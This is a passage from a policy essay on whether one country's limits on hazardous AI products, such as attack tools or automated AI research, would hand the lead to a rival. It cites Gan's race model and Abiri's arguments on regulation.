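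Gan's model gives the objection some support. When the leading country limits its own monthly risk and the other country races, the chance of catastrophe from the leading country's AI falls from 75% to 65%, but the global chance rises from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leading country late in the process, when models are most dangerous, and gives its rival time to catch up, having done less safety research. These numbers depend on a scenario that starts with a very high risk, but the mechanism is plausible, so a badly designed domestic rule could make the world less safe.

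Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that technical leads don't last long enough to justify giving up safety rules. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That figure dates from early 2025, and the AI Futures Project more recently estimated that the United States still led by some months. A short lead also supports both sides of the argument, because it is worth less but a country that slows down can lose it sooner.

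Abiri also argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation, partly by reducing uncertainty. This may be true of clear testing standards, but it is less convincing for a rule that ends a product, since the developer loses that product's sales however clear the rule is.

A better reply is that dropping one capability hardly slows a country's other AI research. If American companies stopped selling attack tools to the public, they could still improve models for medicine, manufacturing and ordinary programming. The government could keep a restricted version for its own defenders, as long as the rule ended sales but allowed research. China might gain some customers for attack tools, but that wouldn't by itself give it the lead in AI.

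Hazardous products also threaten the country that develops them. Criminals can use an American attack tool against American hospitals, and foreign governments may steal the model or learn from its outputs. Gan estimates that a follower that would otherwise catch up in 12 months would need 14.9 months if it learned from the leader half as fast, and 13.5 months if its own research were a quarter slower. Better security could therefore protect a lead while the developer gives up a dangerous product.

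These replies are much weaker for automated AI research, because giving it up would slow a country in almost everything else. A government has good reason to make its limit on that research conditional on a similar, verifiable limit in China. It has much less reason to wait for China before restricting the sale of attack tools or help with biological weapons.
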